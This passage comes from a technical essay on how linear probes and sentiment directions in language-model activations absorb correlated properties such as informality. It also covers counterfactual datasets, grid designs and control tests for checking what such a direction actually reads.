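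Image classifiers show the same trade-off. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added known artefacts to medical images, such as a printed timestamp or extra brightness, and compared the activations of each image with and without the artefact. The difference gave them a true direction, which sentiment researchers don't have. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, the difference of means was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were, although the classifier separated the images better. This comparison slightly favours the difference of means, because the true direction was also calculated from differences between activations.

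The difference of means is the safer choice when other properties vary independently of sentiment. When they are correlated with it, converting weights into a pattern reintroduces the correlated property. In the table above, the discriminant at *r* = 0.5 has a weight of only 0.125 on *b*, but the corresponding pattern is *a* + 0.5*b*, which is the difference of means. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that none of the linear models they discuss can separate signals that are correlated with each other. They also warn that a large artefact with only a slight correlation to the label can dominate the pattern. In the two-property model, for example, if |*b*| is 4 instead of 2, the difference of means misclassifies conflict texts at any correlation above about 0.06.

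### A probe with no need of the second property

The discriminant used informality because doing so improved its accuracy. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may use a correlated property such as informality even when sentiment alone is enough for a perfect score.

Their result concerns the maximum-margin probe, which is the linear boundary that separates the two classes perfectly with the greatest distance to the nearest text. That distance is the margin, and the nearest texts are the margin points. The result matters for ordinary probes because logistic regression converges to the maximum-margin boundary when it is trained long enough, without a regularization penalty, on data it can separate perfectly. Perfect separation is common. Tigges and colleagues fitted their directions to 55 adjectives in a 768-dimensional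 space, where a linear probe can almost always separate 55 points however anyone labels them.

Applied to sentiment, Kumar and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 makes four assumptions:

- The activations are fixed, and their coordinates divide cleanly into sentiment features and other features.
- The sentiment features alone separate positive from negative texts perfectly.
- Consider the "clean" probe, the maximum-margin probe restricted to sentiment features. Among its margin points, the other features also separate positive from negative.
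- The activations are centred on zero, so the boundary passes through the origin.

By the lemma, a maximum-margin probe with access to all the coordinates gives some weight to the other features. It does so even though, under the first two assumptions, the features are already disentangled and using the others would not improve accuracy.

In the proof, we tilt the clean probe by a small angle θ towards the other features, keeping the length of its weight vector the same. Each margin point loses a fraction 1 − cos θ of its distance from the boundary, or roughly θ²/2. It also gains an amount proportional to sin θ, which is roughly θ, because by the third assumption the other features point towards the correct label for all these texts. For a small enough angle, the gain is larger than the loss. Texts further from the boundary may move closer to it, but they stay outside the original margin.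 The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin than the clean one, so the clean one cannot be the maximum-margin probe.

Four reviews are enough to show how a fitted direction absorbs a correlated property. Suppose the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is informality, with a mildly positive review at (1, 0.5), a mildly negative one at (−1, −0.5), a strongly positive one at (3, −0.5) and a strongly negative one at (−3, 0.5). The clean probe uses only the first coordinate and has a margin of 1. Tilting it by 10 degrees towards informality widens the margin to 1.07. The margin is largest, at 1.12, when the tilt is about 27 degrees, which gives informality half as much weight as sentiment. This tilted probe classifies a mildly positive but very formal review at (0.4, −1) as negative, while the clean probe classifies it correctly.

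Informality has no overall correlation with sentiment in these four reviews. The positive and negative reviews both average zero on informality, so the difference of means points along the sentiment axis. The correlation exists only among the mild reviews, but those determine the direction of a maximum-margin probe. Checking that a dataset is balanced overall therefore doesn't prevent this kind of probe from absorbing a correlated property. The property also has to be balanced among the borderline texts, and nobody knows which those are before fitting the probe.

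The lemma doesn't say how much weight the other features get, and a tiny amount would satisfy it. Nor do its conditions always hold. When sentiment occupies a single coordinate, Kumar and colleagues show that the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient: if the other features fail to separate the margin points, the probe ignores them.

They also propose a spuriousness score to measure how far a classifier depends on the wrong property. The score is |1 − *a*/*b*|, where *a* is the classifier's accuracy on conflict texts and *b* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same texts. For the noisy two-property model at *r* = 0.9, the score is 0.88 for the difference of means and 0.72 for the linear discriminant. At *r* = 0.5, the discriminant's score is 0.18.

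Training a classifier on texts that all have the same value of the correlated property gives an estimate of the clean accuracy. This also works in the two-property model. If every text is informal, the class averages are *a* + *b* and −*a* + *b*, and half their difference is *a*. But researchers must first think of informality, and then find enough informal complaints in a dataset where 95% of complaints are formal.

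### Fitting without labels

A direction fitted with labels picks up whatever else differs between the classes. Fitting one without labels, as Tigges and colleagues did with k-means and principal components, can also pick up a property other than sentiment, because these methods find whatever varies most in the activations.

In the two-property model with |*b*| twice |*a*| and no correlation, the first principal component is *b*, the informality direction. Anyone who checked it against sentiment labels would see chance accuracy and discard it. At *r* = 0.9, the first component lies about 25 degrees from *b* and 65 degrees from *a*, and it separates positive from negative texts with 95% accuracy if there is no noise. A researcher could mistake it for a sentiment direction found without labels, even though it mostly represents informality.

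Without noise, the best k-means division into two clusters separates the informal texts from the formal ones, because that leaves the least variation within each cluster. The line between the cluster centres runs along *b* + *ra*, which is informality with sentiment mixed in, the reverse of what the difference of means gave.

Marks and Tegmark found that principal components sometimes followed surface features. For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", the leading components in the smallest LLaMA-2 model grouped the statements by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for statements with "larger" and statements with "smaller". A direction that pointed toward the true statements in one group would therefore point toward the false ones in the other. Both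 groups separated in the same direction only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark attribute these results to salience, meaning that the components capture whichever feature varies most in the chosen texts, and that feature can track truth in one dataset and falsehood in another.

Sparse autoencoders, a newer way to extract directions without labels, are small networks trained to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. A penalty on the total weight keeps the number of features used small. In the two-property model, if features have length one, the network could rebuild the activation of a positive informal text from one feature along *a* and another along *b*, with a total weight of 3, or from a single feature along *a* + *b*, with a weight of about 2.24. The single feature has the smaller penalty, so training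 favours it, and it represents "positive and informal" rather than either property alone.

Autoencoders are usually trained on broad text, so a correlation found only in film reviews may not affect them much, although one that holds across the whole language still will. But researchers usually then use labeled texts to search thousands of features for the one that best separates positive texts from negative ones. If they use reviews in which praise is informal, the search can select a feature that represents only informality.

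Fitting a direction without labels also doesn't remove the difference between weights and patterns. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, independent component analysis, an unsupervised method, produced large weights in an area where the signal was absent, as the supervised classifiers did.

### Agreement between methods

Tigges and colleagues' five methods found similar directions in GPT-2 small, which would not have happened if each method had been fitting random noise in its own way. But all five methods used the same adjectives, so their agreement does not rule out a correlated property.

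In the two-property model, the three methods can agree closely on a direction that is far from *a*, the actual sentiment direction. At *r* = 0.9, with unit noise, the cosine similarity is 99.8% between the difference of means and the first principal component, 96% between the difference of means and the linear discriminant, and 94% between the discriminant and the component. Their similarities to *a* are only 49% for the difference of means, 42% for the component and 70% for the discriminant.

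This is because all three methods use the same few quantities. The difference of means uses the class averages, the discriminant adds the covariance within classes, and the principal component uses the covariance across all the texts. Each of these quantities depends on the correlation *r*. Applying more methods to the same texts would therefore add little, as would collecting more texts of the same kind, which reduces the noise but doesn't change *r*.

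Fitting the same method to different texts is a much better check. Suppose that in a second dataset the praise is formal and the complaints are chatty, so that the correlation is −0.9. The difference of means is then *a* − 0.9*b*, and its cosine similarity with the first direction is −0.53, which correctly shows that the two fits differ greatly. Averaging them gives *a*. Pooling the two datasets in equal parts does the same, because the correlations cancel.

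Marks and Tegmark trained probes for truth on statements about cities. In this dataset, true statements tend to be more probable, with a correlation of 0.85 between truth and probability. In the negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", the correlation is −0.63. Probes trained on both kinds generalised better to other datasets than probes trained on the plain statements alone, and most of the improvement came on other negated statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to training data made up of "larger than" statements also improved accuracy, even on datasets with a quite different structure.

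The results for changing the model's behaviour were less consistent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the negated city statements made the difference-of-means direction more effective, but adding the "smaller than" statements cut its score for making the model treat false statements as true from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it. Opposed datasets cancel the correlations they were built to reverse, but they may introduce others.

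## Building texts in which sentiment and a correlated property disagree

If researchers can't find datasets with opposite correlations to combine, they can write, edit or select texts so that sentiment varies independently of the property they suspect. They can use these texts to fit a less confounded direction or to test an existing one, as long as they don't use the same text for both.

### Crossing sentiment with one other property

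The simplest design is a two-by-two grid, with the same number of texts for each combination of sentiment and the rival property:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Loved it, total blast" | "The film is a considerable achievement" |
| Complaint | "Ugh, total snoozefest" | "The film is a considerable disappointment" |

If praise is usually informal, most ordinary reviews fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells. The other two cells contain the conflict texts. When all four cells contain the same number of texts, sentiment and informality are uncorrelated, and half the difference of means in the two-property model is *a* alone.

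The grid can also measure how much a correlated property contaminates an existing direction. The difference-of-means direction fitted at a correlation of 0.9, with informality twice as strong as sentiment, gave readings of 4.6 for informal praise, −2.6 for formal praise, 2.6 for informal complaints and −4.6 for formal complaints. Praise averages 1.0 and complaints −1.0, a difference of 2, while informal texts average 3.6 and formal texts −3.6, a difference of 7.2. Changing the register therefore moves the reading 3.6 times as far as changing the sentiment.

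A grid can also separate the components of sentiment. Crossing the adjective with negation gives "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". In that order, the scores along a word-valence direction should be high, high, low, low. If the direction instead gives a lower score to any text containing "not", they should be high, low, high, low. Scores along a sentiment direction should be high, low, low, high. Any two of these patterns agree on exactly two of the four texts, so the grid can distinguish all three.

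Each further property doubles the number of cells, so crossing sentiment with five correlated properties takes 64 cells. Researchers usually cross sentiment with one or two and try to hold the rest constant. Some cells are hard to fill with natural writing. For example, a gleeful complaint tends to sound sarcastic, which adds an unintended difference between the cells.

### Pairs that differ only in the verdict

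A matched pair consists of a positive and a negative version of one text. Subtracting the negative version's activation from the positive one's cancels whatever the two share. In the two-property model, the difference is 2*a* plus noise, whether both versions are informal or both are formal. So, unlike with a grid, researchers don't have to name every rival property in advance, as long as both versions have each one to the same degree.

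This protection fails if the writer changes something else along with the verdict. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the praise is informal and the complaint formal, while the other pairs match in formality. Half the average difference is then *a* + 0.1*b*, which lies about 11 degrees from *a* if *b* is twice as long. At 25%, the direction can no longer classify conflict texts. These slips usually don't cancel out in the average, because a writer's habits mostly go one way.

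Other pairs can keep the sentiment the same and change the correlated property, like the two examples of praise in the grid. Both texts in such a pair should score nearly the same on a direction that represents sentiment.

Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" preserves the topic, length and grammar, but it changes word valence as well as sentiment. To separate the two, some pairs of texts must reverse the sentiment another way, such as by deleting "not", or use no evaluative words.

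### Film reviews with the verdict reversed

The best-known matched pairs for sentiment come from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers dropped the longest fifth of a collection of IMDB reviews and took 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two crowd workers revised each review so that the opposite label applied, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one for each of 2,440 originals.

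The workers reversed the sentiment of reviews in many ways. Some replaced adjectives, and others changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", wrote that something was "supposed" to be fantastic, or put scare quotes around "realistic". When two workers edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by an average of only 25.5%, and by 16.2% for the longest reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on about 1,700 originals, on their revisions, or on both. The table shows the results for a linear classifier that uses only word frequencies and for BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google.

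| Training reviews | Word frequencies, on originals | Word frequencies, on revisions | BERT, on originals | BERT, on revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| Revisions | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The word-frequency classifier fell to chance on the revisions, partly because it had learned words such as "horror" as signs of a negative review and "romantic" as signs of a positive one. Workers had no reason to edit those words, so a negative review of a horror film still contained "horror" after it was revised to be positive. With both versions in the training data, "horror" appeared equally often under each label and stopped predicting either. Doubling the number of originals instead of adding revisions raised accuracy on the revisions only to 54.3%.

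Irrelevant words account for only part of the drop. A revision that adds "supposed" before "fantastic" still contains "fantastic", and a classifier that ignores word order may miss the change. To test the leftover text more directly, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either verdict, yet the word-frequency classifier trained on it still reached 57.8% accuracy on intact originals, while BERT reached 49.2%.

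The main danger in fitting a direction to these pairs is that edited text has its own style. BERT could tell originals from revisions with 77.3% accuracy. This does little harm if half the originals are positive and half negative, as they were here, because editing is then uncorrelated with sentiment. If all the originals were positive, every negative text would be an edited one, and a probe could learn to recognise editing instead of sentiment.

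### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

A review's overall verdict usually depends on several smaller judgements. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had crowd workers change these one at a time in restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. A worker might make the food bad, or remove any mention of it, while leaving the service, ambiance and noise as they were. This produced 15,089 texts from 2,299 originals. Five people labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. The majority label matched the intended one for 99% of the edits.

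Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, compared with 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. If a direction represents the overall verdict, the changes in projection onto it should follow roughly the same order. The edits that remove an aspect also separate sentiment from topic. Deleting a complaint about the food raised the rating by 1.37 stars, and deleting praise of it lowered the rating by 1.02. The projection onto a sentiment direction should therefore change in opposite ways in the two cases, whereas the projection onto a direction for food as a topic should change the same way in both.

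The distances between the original reviews and these edits cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no change, so many workers rewrote most of the review. The other aspects kept their values according to the labels, which don't cover tone or length.

Abraham and colleagues used the edited pairs to grade methods for estimating how much a concept, such as good food, affects a classifier's output. The grading required the pairs because they provide the right answer to compare each estimate against. Several of the methods use linear probes or directions in activation space. Most did worse than a baseline that looked up another review with the desired aspect labels and compared the outputs.

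### Writing, checking and splitting the texts

Templates, such as the one Tigges and colleagues used for film adjectives, give the tightest control but little variety. Crowd workers write more naturally but cost money; Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents for a revision that took about five minutes. Language models are cheaper than crowd workers, but a model may use the same few phrases whenever it is asked to write praise.

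Variety in the edits matters because a dataset edited in only one way can make genuine evidence look irrelevant. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, studied this in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models on pairs whose labels workers had reversed only by inserting words. These models scored 79.3% on new pairs edited the same way, but 55.0% on pairs where the label depended on negation. Models trained on the same amount of ordinary data scored 69.3% on the negation pairs.

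The same mechanism applies to sentiment. If every edit swaps an adjective, "not" appears equally often in the positive and negative versions, just as "horror" did, and a probe learns to ignore it. Joshi and He prove that, in a linear model where genuine and spurious evidence are equally strong, editing only part of the genuine evidence gives a worse classifier than not editing at all whenever that part makes up less than about 77% of the genuine evidence (in squared length). They also found that crowd edits for the inference task strengthened two existing biases, including a link between negation words and a particular label.

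Someone other than the writer should check that each text's sentiment changed and, separately, that nothing else did. Kaushik and colleagues rejected reviews that were spam or whose sentiment hadn't changed, which covers only the first check. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter routine. The editor may not fix even awkward phrasing, and it may declare an edit impossible. A language model then judges the rewrite, seeing only the input, the rewrite and the target. A failed rewrite gets one correction and a second judgement, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. For training and test sets, the editor also removes explicit statements of the label. Discarding failures biases the remaining set toward texts that were easy to edit.

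Topic is easy to match by writing about the same subject in both classes. Length needs more care than a limit such as "15 to 35 words", because most texts in one class can still be near the top of the range. Length also affects readings directly when researchers average activations over all the tokens of a text, as they often do. If one word carries the evaluation, it gets a tenth of the weight in a ten-token text but a fortieth in a forty-token one.

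Finally, the texts must be divided into training and test sets so that all versions of a story are in the same set. Suppose that eight positive versions of a restaurant story all mention that the staff "told everyone in good time". If six are in the training set and two in the test set, a probe can score well by detecting that detail instead of sentiment. Abraham and colleagues kept versions together, and they also made a smaller training set with only one text per original so that models couldn't learn the effect of an edit by comparing versions. Statistical analyses must also treat the versions of a story as a group, because a thousand versions of 50 stories provide much less independent evidence than a thousand different stories.

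### Thirty-seven properties in competition

A grid can also show which of two properties a probe tracks more closely when its training data doesn't separate them. An August 2026 study did this on a large scale. A human designed the experiments and wrote up the results, and language models carried out the experiments using an automated research scaffold, which is software from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

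The study covered 37 properties with two values each, such as Spanish or English, formal or casual, and lying or accurate. Of the 666 possible pairs of properties, 663 could form a complete grid with all four combinations of values. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the passages, drawing topics for both classes from the same pool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked both properties in each passage. The researcher trained classifiers on two opposite cells of the grid, such as Spanish code and English prose, then tested them on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. One kind of classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged over the passage. Another was the whole model, fine-tuned.

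The score for each contest was the average log-odds in favour of one property over the other in the two conflict cells, measured in nats (natural-log units). The researcher then gave each property *i* a single strength *Sᵢ*, chosen so that the differences matched the scores as closely as possible:

score of *i* against *j* ≈ *Sᵢ* − *Sⱼ*

Chess ratings work in much the same way. To test the formula, the researcher left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. For probes, the predicted winner was correct in 96.5% of pairs, and the predictions accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores. For fine-tuned models, the figures were 92.4% and 74%. Both properties in a left-out pair still appeared in many other pairs, so this doesn't show that anyone could predict the strength of a new property from its description.

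The larger the average activation difference a property produced, the more strongly probes tracked that property, as the two-property model predicts. Anyone fitting a sentiment direction can therefore estimate beforehand the risk that it will track a rival property instead, by measuring on a balanced grid how far sentiment and each rival shift the activations. The ranking of properties by how strongly probes tracked them was nearly the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

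The 37 properties did not include positive versus negative sentiment. The closest was emotional tone, defined as strongly emotional versus detached wording, which is nearer to arousal. In one example, a classifier had learned from texts in which emotional tone and lying went together. It labelled an emotional but truthful passage "emotional" by 10.4 nats, or odds of about 33,000 to 1, and a flat passage of outrageous lies "not emotional" by 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1. These are only two illustrative passages, and it's unclear whether the classifier was a probe or a fine-tuned model. For probes, making the losing property (the one that didn't determine the label) more blatant moved the score by only 0.22 nats on average and reversed one contest in 663. Naming the intended property in an instruction before the passage also barely changed the probes' scores.

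In a separate experiment, a model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones learned to tell them apart by mood. When the confident texts were sad and the hesitant ones happy, it learned to use confidence instead. This kind of switch from one property to the other occurred almost only with fine-tuning.

The study also tested two remedies. The first was to add some conflict texts, labelled by the weaker property. This helped both probes and fine-tuned models, and the benefit depended on the number of such texts rather than their share of the data. The second was to add one whole conflict cell and hold out the last. This shifted nearly every contest towards the intended property by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the held-out cell right for 69% of pairs. It failed consistently when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats. It is unclear from the write-up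 whether the results for the second remedy come from probes, so they may not apply to probes.

In the two-property model, how much a third cell helps depends on how the direction is fitted. If formal praise is added as the third cell to informal praise and formal complaints, in equal numbers, the positive texts average *a* and the negative texts average −*a* − *b*. Half the difference between these averages gives the direction *a* + 0.5*b*. With a threshold halfway between the averages, this direction classifies informal complaints correctly only if *b* is less than about 1.15 times as long as *a*. A maximum-margin probe finds *a* exactly if there is no noise and the two vectors are at right angles. Adding informal complaints as the fourth cell solves the problem for both methods.

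The researcher rated the study slightly below the standard of a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Because AI wrote so much of the code, the researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The main worry was the generated passages, which had only been spot-checked. Their lengths matched in the test cells but not in the training cells. The safest finding is the link between a probe's preference and activation differences, since simple algebra also predicts it.

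### One event in sixteen versions

Du and colleagues combined matched pairs with a larger grid that crossed sentiment with eight ways of telling a story. They had GPT-4o write 300 neutral events, each with a parallel good and bad outcome. In one, a restaurant changes a reservation time and either informs its customers well or confuses them. GPT-4o then wrote eight versions of each outcome, one in each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and one for each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). All 16 texts passed the quality checks for 221 events, which gives 221 × 8 × 2 = 3,536 texts.

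Without seeing the labels, a human annotator checked 80 items, each with two versions of the same event. The annotator matched every version to its intended tone or audience and found the event and outcome intact each time. GPT-4o mini agreed in 92.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the question. The check used only one annotator, so it doesn't measure how often two people would agree.

The researchers ran the texts through versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They split the data by event, using 155 events for fitting, 33 for tuning and 33 for testing. They define the shared sentiment direction as the direction of the average difference between positive and negative versions of the fitting events.

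The direction closely matches averages from the test events, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975. The researchers took these averages over all four tones together and separately over all four audiences. In individual pairs, the direction accounts for only 17% to 30% of the squared length, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 57 to 66 degrees.

These two results are compatible because averaging shrinks whatever is specific to each event. Suppose that each difference is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an event-specific part of length 2 in its own random direction. The shared part is then 20% of the squared length. Averaging over *n* independent pairs shrinks the event-specific part to 2/√*n*, so the cosine between the average and the shared direction is 1/√(1 + 4/*n*), or 0.94 with 33 pairs. A cosine near 0.96 therefore shows that the pairs share a component, but not that this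 component makes up most of the change in any one pair. Because these cosines pool the tones, they could also hide a single tone that behaves differently.

Du and colleagues then removed the shared direction from each difference. The remainder kept 83% to 91% of the original length, which restates the earlier result in terms of length rather than squared length. If the remainder were unrelated to tone and audience, shuffling those labels within each event would not affect how accurately a simple classifier could identify them from it. Instead, the classifier's accuracy with the real labels was 5 to 36 percentage points above the 95th percentile of its accuracies with shuffled labels.

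For both tone and audience, two dimensions captured 90% to 95% of the variation among the four average remainders. These percentages describe only the averages, and much of the full remainder may be specific to single events. The researchers estimated a three-dimensional space for tone and another for audience from the fitting events, then erased each from the stored differences for the test events. Their measures of tone or audience information fell to between 46% and 64% of their original levels. Erasing random spaces of the same size left the measures almost unchanged, and erasing spaces estimated from shuffled labels left them at 97% to 99% of their original levels.

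The erased spaces are at right angles to the shared sentiment direction, so the erasure was also guaranteed to preserve the component along that direction. Because the researchers altered only stored activations, the experiment doesn't show whether a model uses the erased information.

A steering experiment in Llama addressed that question for tone. The researchers made a direction for each tone, removed its component along the shared sentiment direction, and added the result at layer 20 while the model wrote a sentence. The prompt specified an event, an outcome and a different tone from the one they were adding. The added vector was large, about 78% as long as the activation. They compared the steered sentences with unsteered ones and with sentences steered along a random direction, towards a wrong tone or towards the opposite tone. GPT-4o, which was not told how each sentence was steered,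 chose the one steered towards the intended tone in 92.8% of 608 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 93.6% of the same comparisons. The weakest result came from steering enthusiastic prompts towards restraint, which beat steering towards a wrong tone in 22 of 32 cases.

The steered sentences kept the requested outcome in 150 of 152 cases. But the prompt told the model to keep the outcome unchanged, which weakens the evidence that the direction separates tone from sentiment. A tone direction that also carried some sentiment might have produced the same result. A stricter test would leave the outcome open and measure whether changing the tone makes favourable endings more common.

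Du and colleagues also tested whether their formal-to-casual direction transferred to human writing. It ordered 18 of 20 sentence pairs correctly, whereas random directions averaged about 10. In a test of audience, steering Llama towards child-friendly wording beat steering it along a random direction in 19 of 20 comparisons, although 5 of the 20 steered outputs had surface flaws.

### What the remainder says about one sentiment direction

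Du and colleagues' results support the idea of "one sentiment direction" if it means that positive and negative texts differ, on average, along a common direction. Because each pair holds the tone or audience fixed, that direction can't simply be a direction for tone or audience. But the results rule out, at least for the models and texts they studied, the idea that reversing a text's sentiment moves its activation only along that direction.

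The two versions of an event differ in content as well as sentiment. A message that arrives on time and one that confuses people involve different facts and words, which a model also has to represent, so there would be a remainder even if the model represented sentiment along a single direction. The large remainder therefore doesn't mean that most of the model's representation of sentiment lies outside the shared direction.

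The part of the remainder that depends on tone is more interesting. In the two-property model, tone adds the same vector to positive and negative texts, so it should cancel within each pair. It doesn't cancel here. One way to describe this is to add an interaction term:

*h* = *sa* + *cb* + *scg* + noise

The difference within a pair is then 2*a* + 2*cg*, which depends on the tone *c*. This could be because the model represents formal and casual praise differently, or because the texts use different words. An enthusiastic writer might describe a success as "thrilling" and a failure as "shocking", while a restrained one might write "adequate" and "limited". The difference between the first two words isn't the same as the difference between the second two, even in a model that represents sentiment identically in every tone.

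The matching can't remove a confound in the shared sentiment direction. All 221 events contrast a good outcome with a bad one, usually in words with the corresponding valence, so the direction might track how well things turned out or how pleasant the words are, rather than what the author thinks. A direction that tracked either property would also generalise to unseen events and to every tone in the dataset. The human-written sentences can't rule this out because they tested only the tone direction. To separate the possibilities, we would need texts such as a favourable review of a book about a disaster, or "no more problems since I installed it".

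## Testing what the direction reads

Many tests of a direction need only stored activations, so they take little compute. Some rule out little more than chance, while others can rule out a particular correlated property. The two-property model helps distinguish these two kinds of test because it shows how a pure sentiment direction and a pure informality direction would each score.

### Random directions

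The weakest control compares the fitted direction with random ones. In the two-property model with a correlation of 0.9, informality twice as strong as sentiment, and unit noise, a random direction in a 768-dimensional space typically classifies 47% to 53% of texts correctly. The sentiment direction *a* gets 84%, but *b*, which reads only informality, gets 93%. Both easily beat the random directions, so the comparison shows only that the result isn't due to chance.

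Directions fitted to shuffled labels are a slightly stronger baseline than random directions. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction fitted to shuffled labels tends to lie where they vary most, while a random one usually doesn't. However, a direction that represents a correlated property such as informality, rather than sentiment, would still beat this baseline.

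### The texts with the highest readings

Another common check is to look at the texts with the highest readings. Suppose a direction reads only informality, in data where 95% of informal texts are praise. The 20 texts with the highest readings will then be informal, and about 19 of them will be praise, so anyone who expects a sentiment direction will think they have found one.

Tigges and colleagues warn that this kind of inspection is prone to illusions and can't replace statistical tests. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found the same weakness in a study of an image classifier. The top images for its "car" probe showed cars, but usually with roads, plants and buildings around them, so the images alone didn't reveal which of these the probe was using. Maps of how much each part of an image contributed were more informative, showing that probes for "building"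 often responded to the upper corners of the picture, probably as a sign of sky.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also point out that researchers scrutinise directions found without labels, because they have to work out what those directions mean, but rarely question directions they fitted to their own labels. It helps to sample texts from the whole range of readings and to look closely at the errors. In the informality example, the most useful of the top 20 texts is the one complaint.

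### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough freedom can learn almost any labels, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity rather than anything about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabels the whole dataset accordingly, so "walk" might be labelled "adjective" everywhere it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

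*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe on part-of-speech labelling. The probe reached about 94.3% accuracy on the real labels and 74.5% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 19.8 percentage points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on this task than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

The interpretation of the control score is disputed. The prompting probe had looked the most selective by another test, so the researchers questioned the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Activations also encode word identity, which makes a lookup table easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language because it gives each word one fixed label, so "love" must always be a noun or always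 a verb, and the best solution is pure memorisation.

A more serious problem for a sentiment direction is that a proxy direction would also be highly selective. Informality, for example, predicts the sentiment labels but not random ones, so an informality probe does well on the real task and badly on the control. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that a direction represents sentiment, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says it indicates that the representation encodes the target property.

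Selectivity can also add no information beyond accuracy. If the test adjectives never appear in the training set, as in Tigges and colleagues' split, no probe can predict their random labels better than chance. Control accuracy is then about 50%, so selectivity is about 50 points less than accuracy.

Control labels are more useful when the researcher designs them around a suspected property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in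 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The equivalent for sentiment is to shuffle the labels separately within informal and formal texts, or to calculate the AUROC within each register. The AUROC of a pure informality direction then falls to 0.5. The difference-of-means direction from the two-property model still gets 0.75, because it contains some sentiment. The test can therefore detect a pure proxy, but a direction that passes may still be mostly informality.

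### Baselines from words alone

If word counts predict sentiment as well as a direction does, we need not suppose that the direction represents anything beyond words. Kaushik and colleagues' word-frequency classifier reached 80% accuracy on ordinary film reviews, so a probe that only matched it on those reviews would be unimpressive. Static embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence, are a stronger baseline because they place words of similar meaning close together.

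Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, imagine a representation that encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words. It would do worse than static embeddings overall, although it contains exactly what they lack. They therefore train one probe on the baseline *B* and another on *B* together with the activation *h*, and measure

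performance(*B* and *h*) − performance(*B*)

They tested both methods on sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, using ELMo, an older network with one static layer and two layers that use context. They measured performance in bits, and a balanced positive-or-negative label contains one bit. With subtraction, the two contextual layers beat the static one by 0.18 and 0.13 bits. With the conditional method, the gains were 0.17 and 0.13 bits. In theory, the conditional gain can't be smaller than the subtraction gain, because a probe can ignore extra inputs, so the 0.01 difference is probably estimation error. The similar results suggest that the contextual layers kept nearly all the sentiment information in the static embeddings and added more.

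Researchers can use the same method with any rival property as the baseline. If *B* is a correct label for informality, the reading along a pure informality direction adds no information about sentiment beyond *B*. But the reading along a sentiment direction contaminated by informality does, because a classifier given *B* can subtract the effect of informality and recover the sentiment, just as Haufe and colleagues' classifier subtracted the heartbeat.

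### New domains and languages

A direction fitted to film reviews should also work on restaurant reviews if it represents sentiment. A direction that represents a correlated property may work there too, depending on how strongly that property correlates with sentiment in the new data. If informality and sentiment correlate at 0.8 in restaurant reviews, the difference-of-means direction from the two-property model is still 90% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 55% in a domain where they are uncorrelated. Researchers should therefore measure the suspected correlation in the new domain before treating success there as evidence that the direction represents sentiment.

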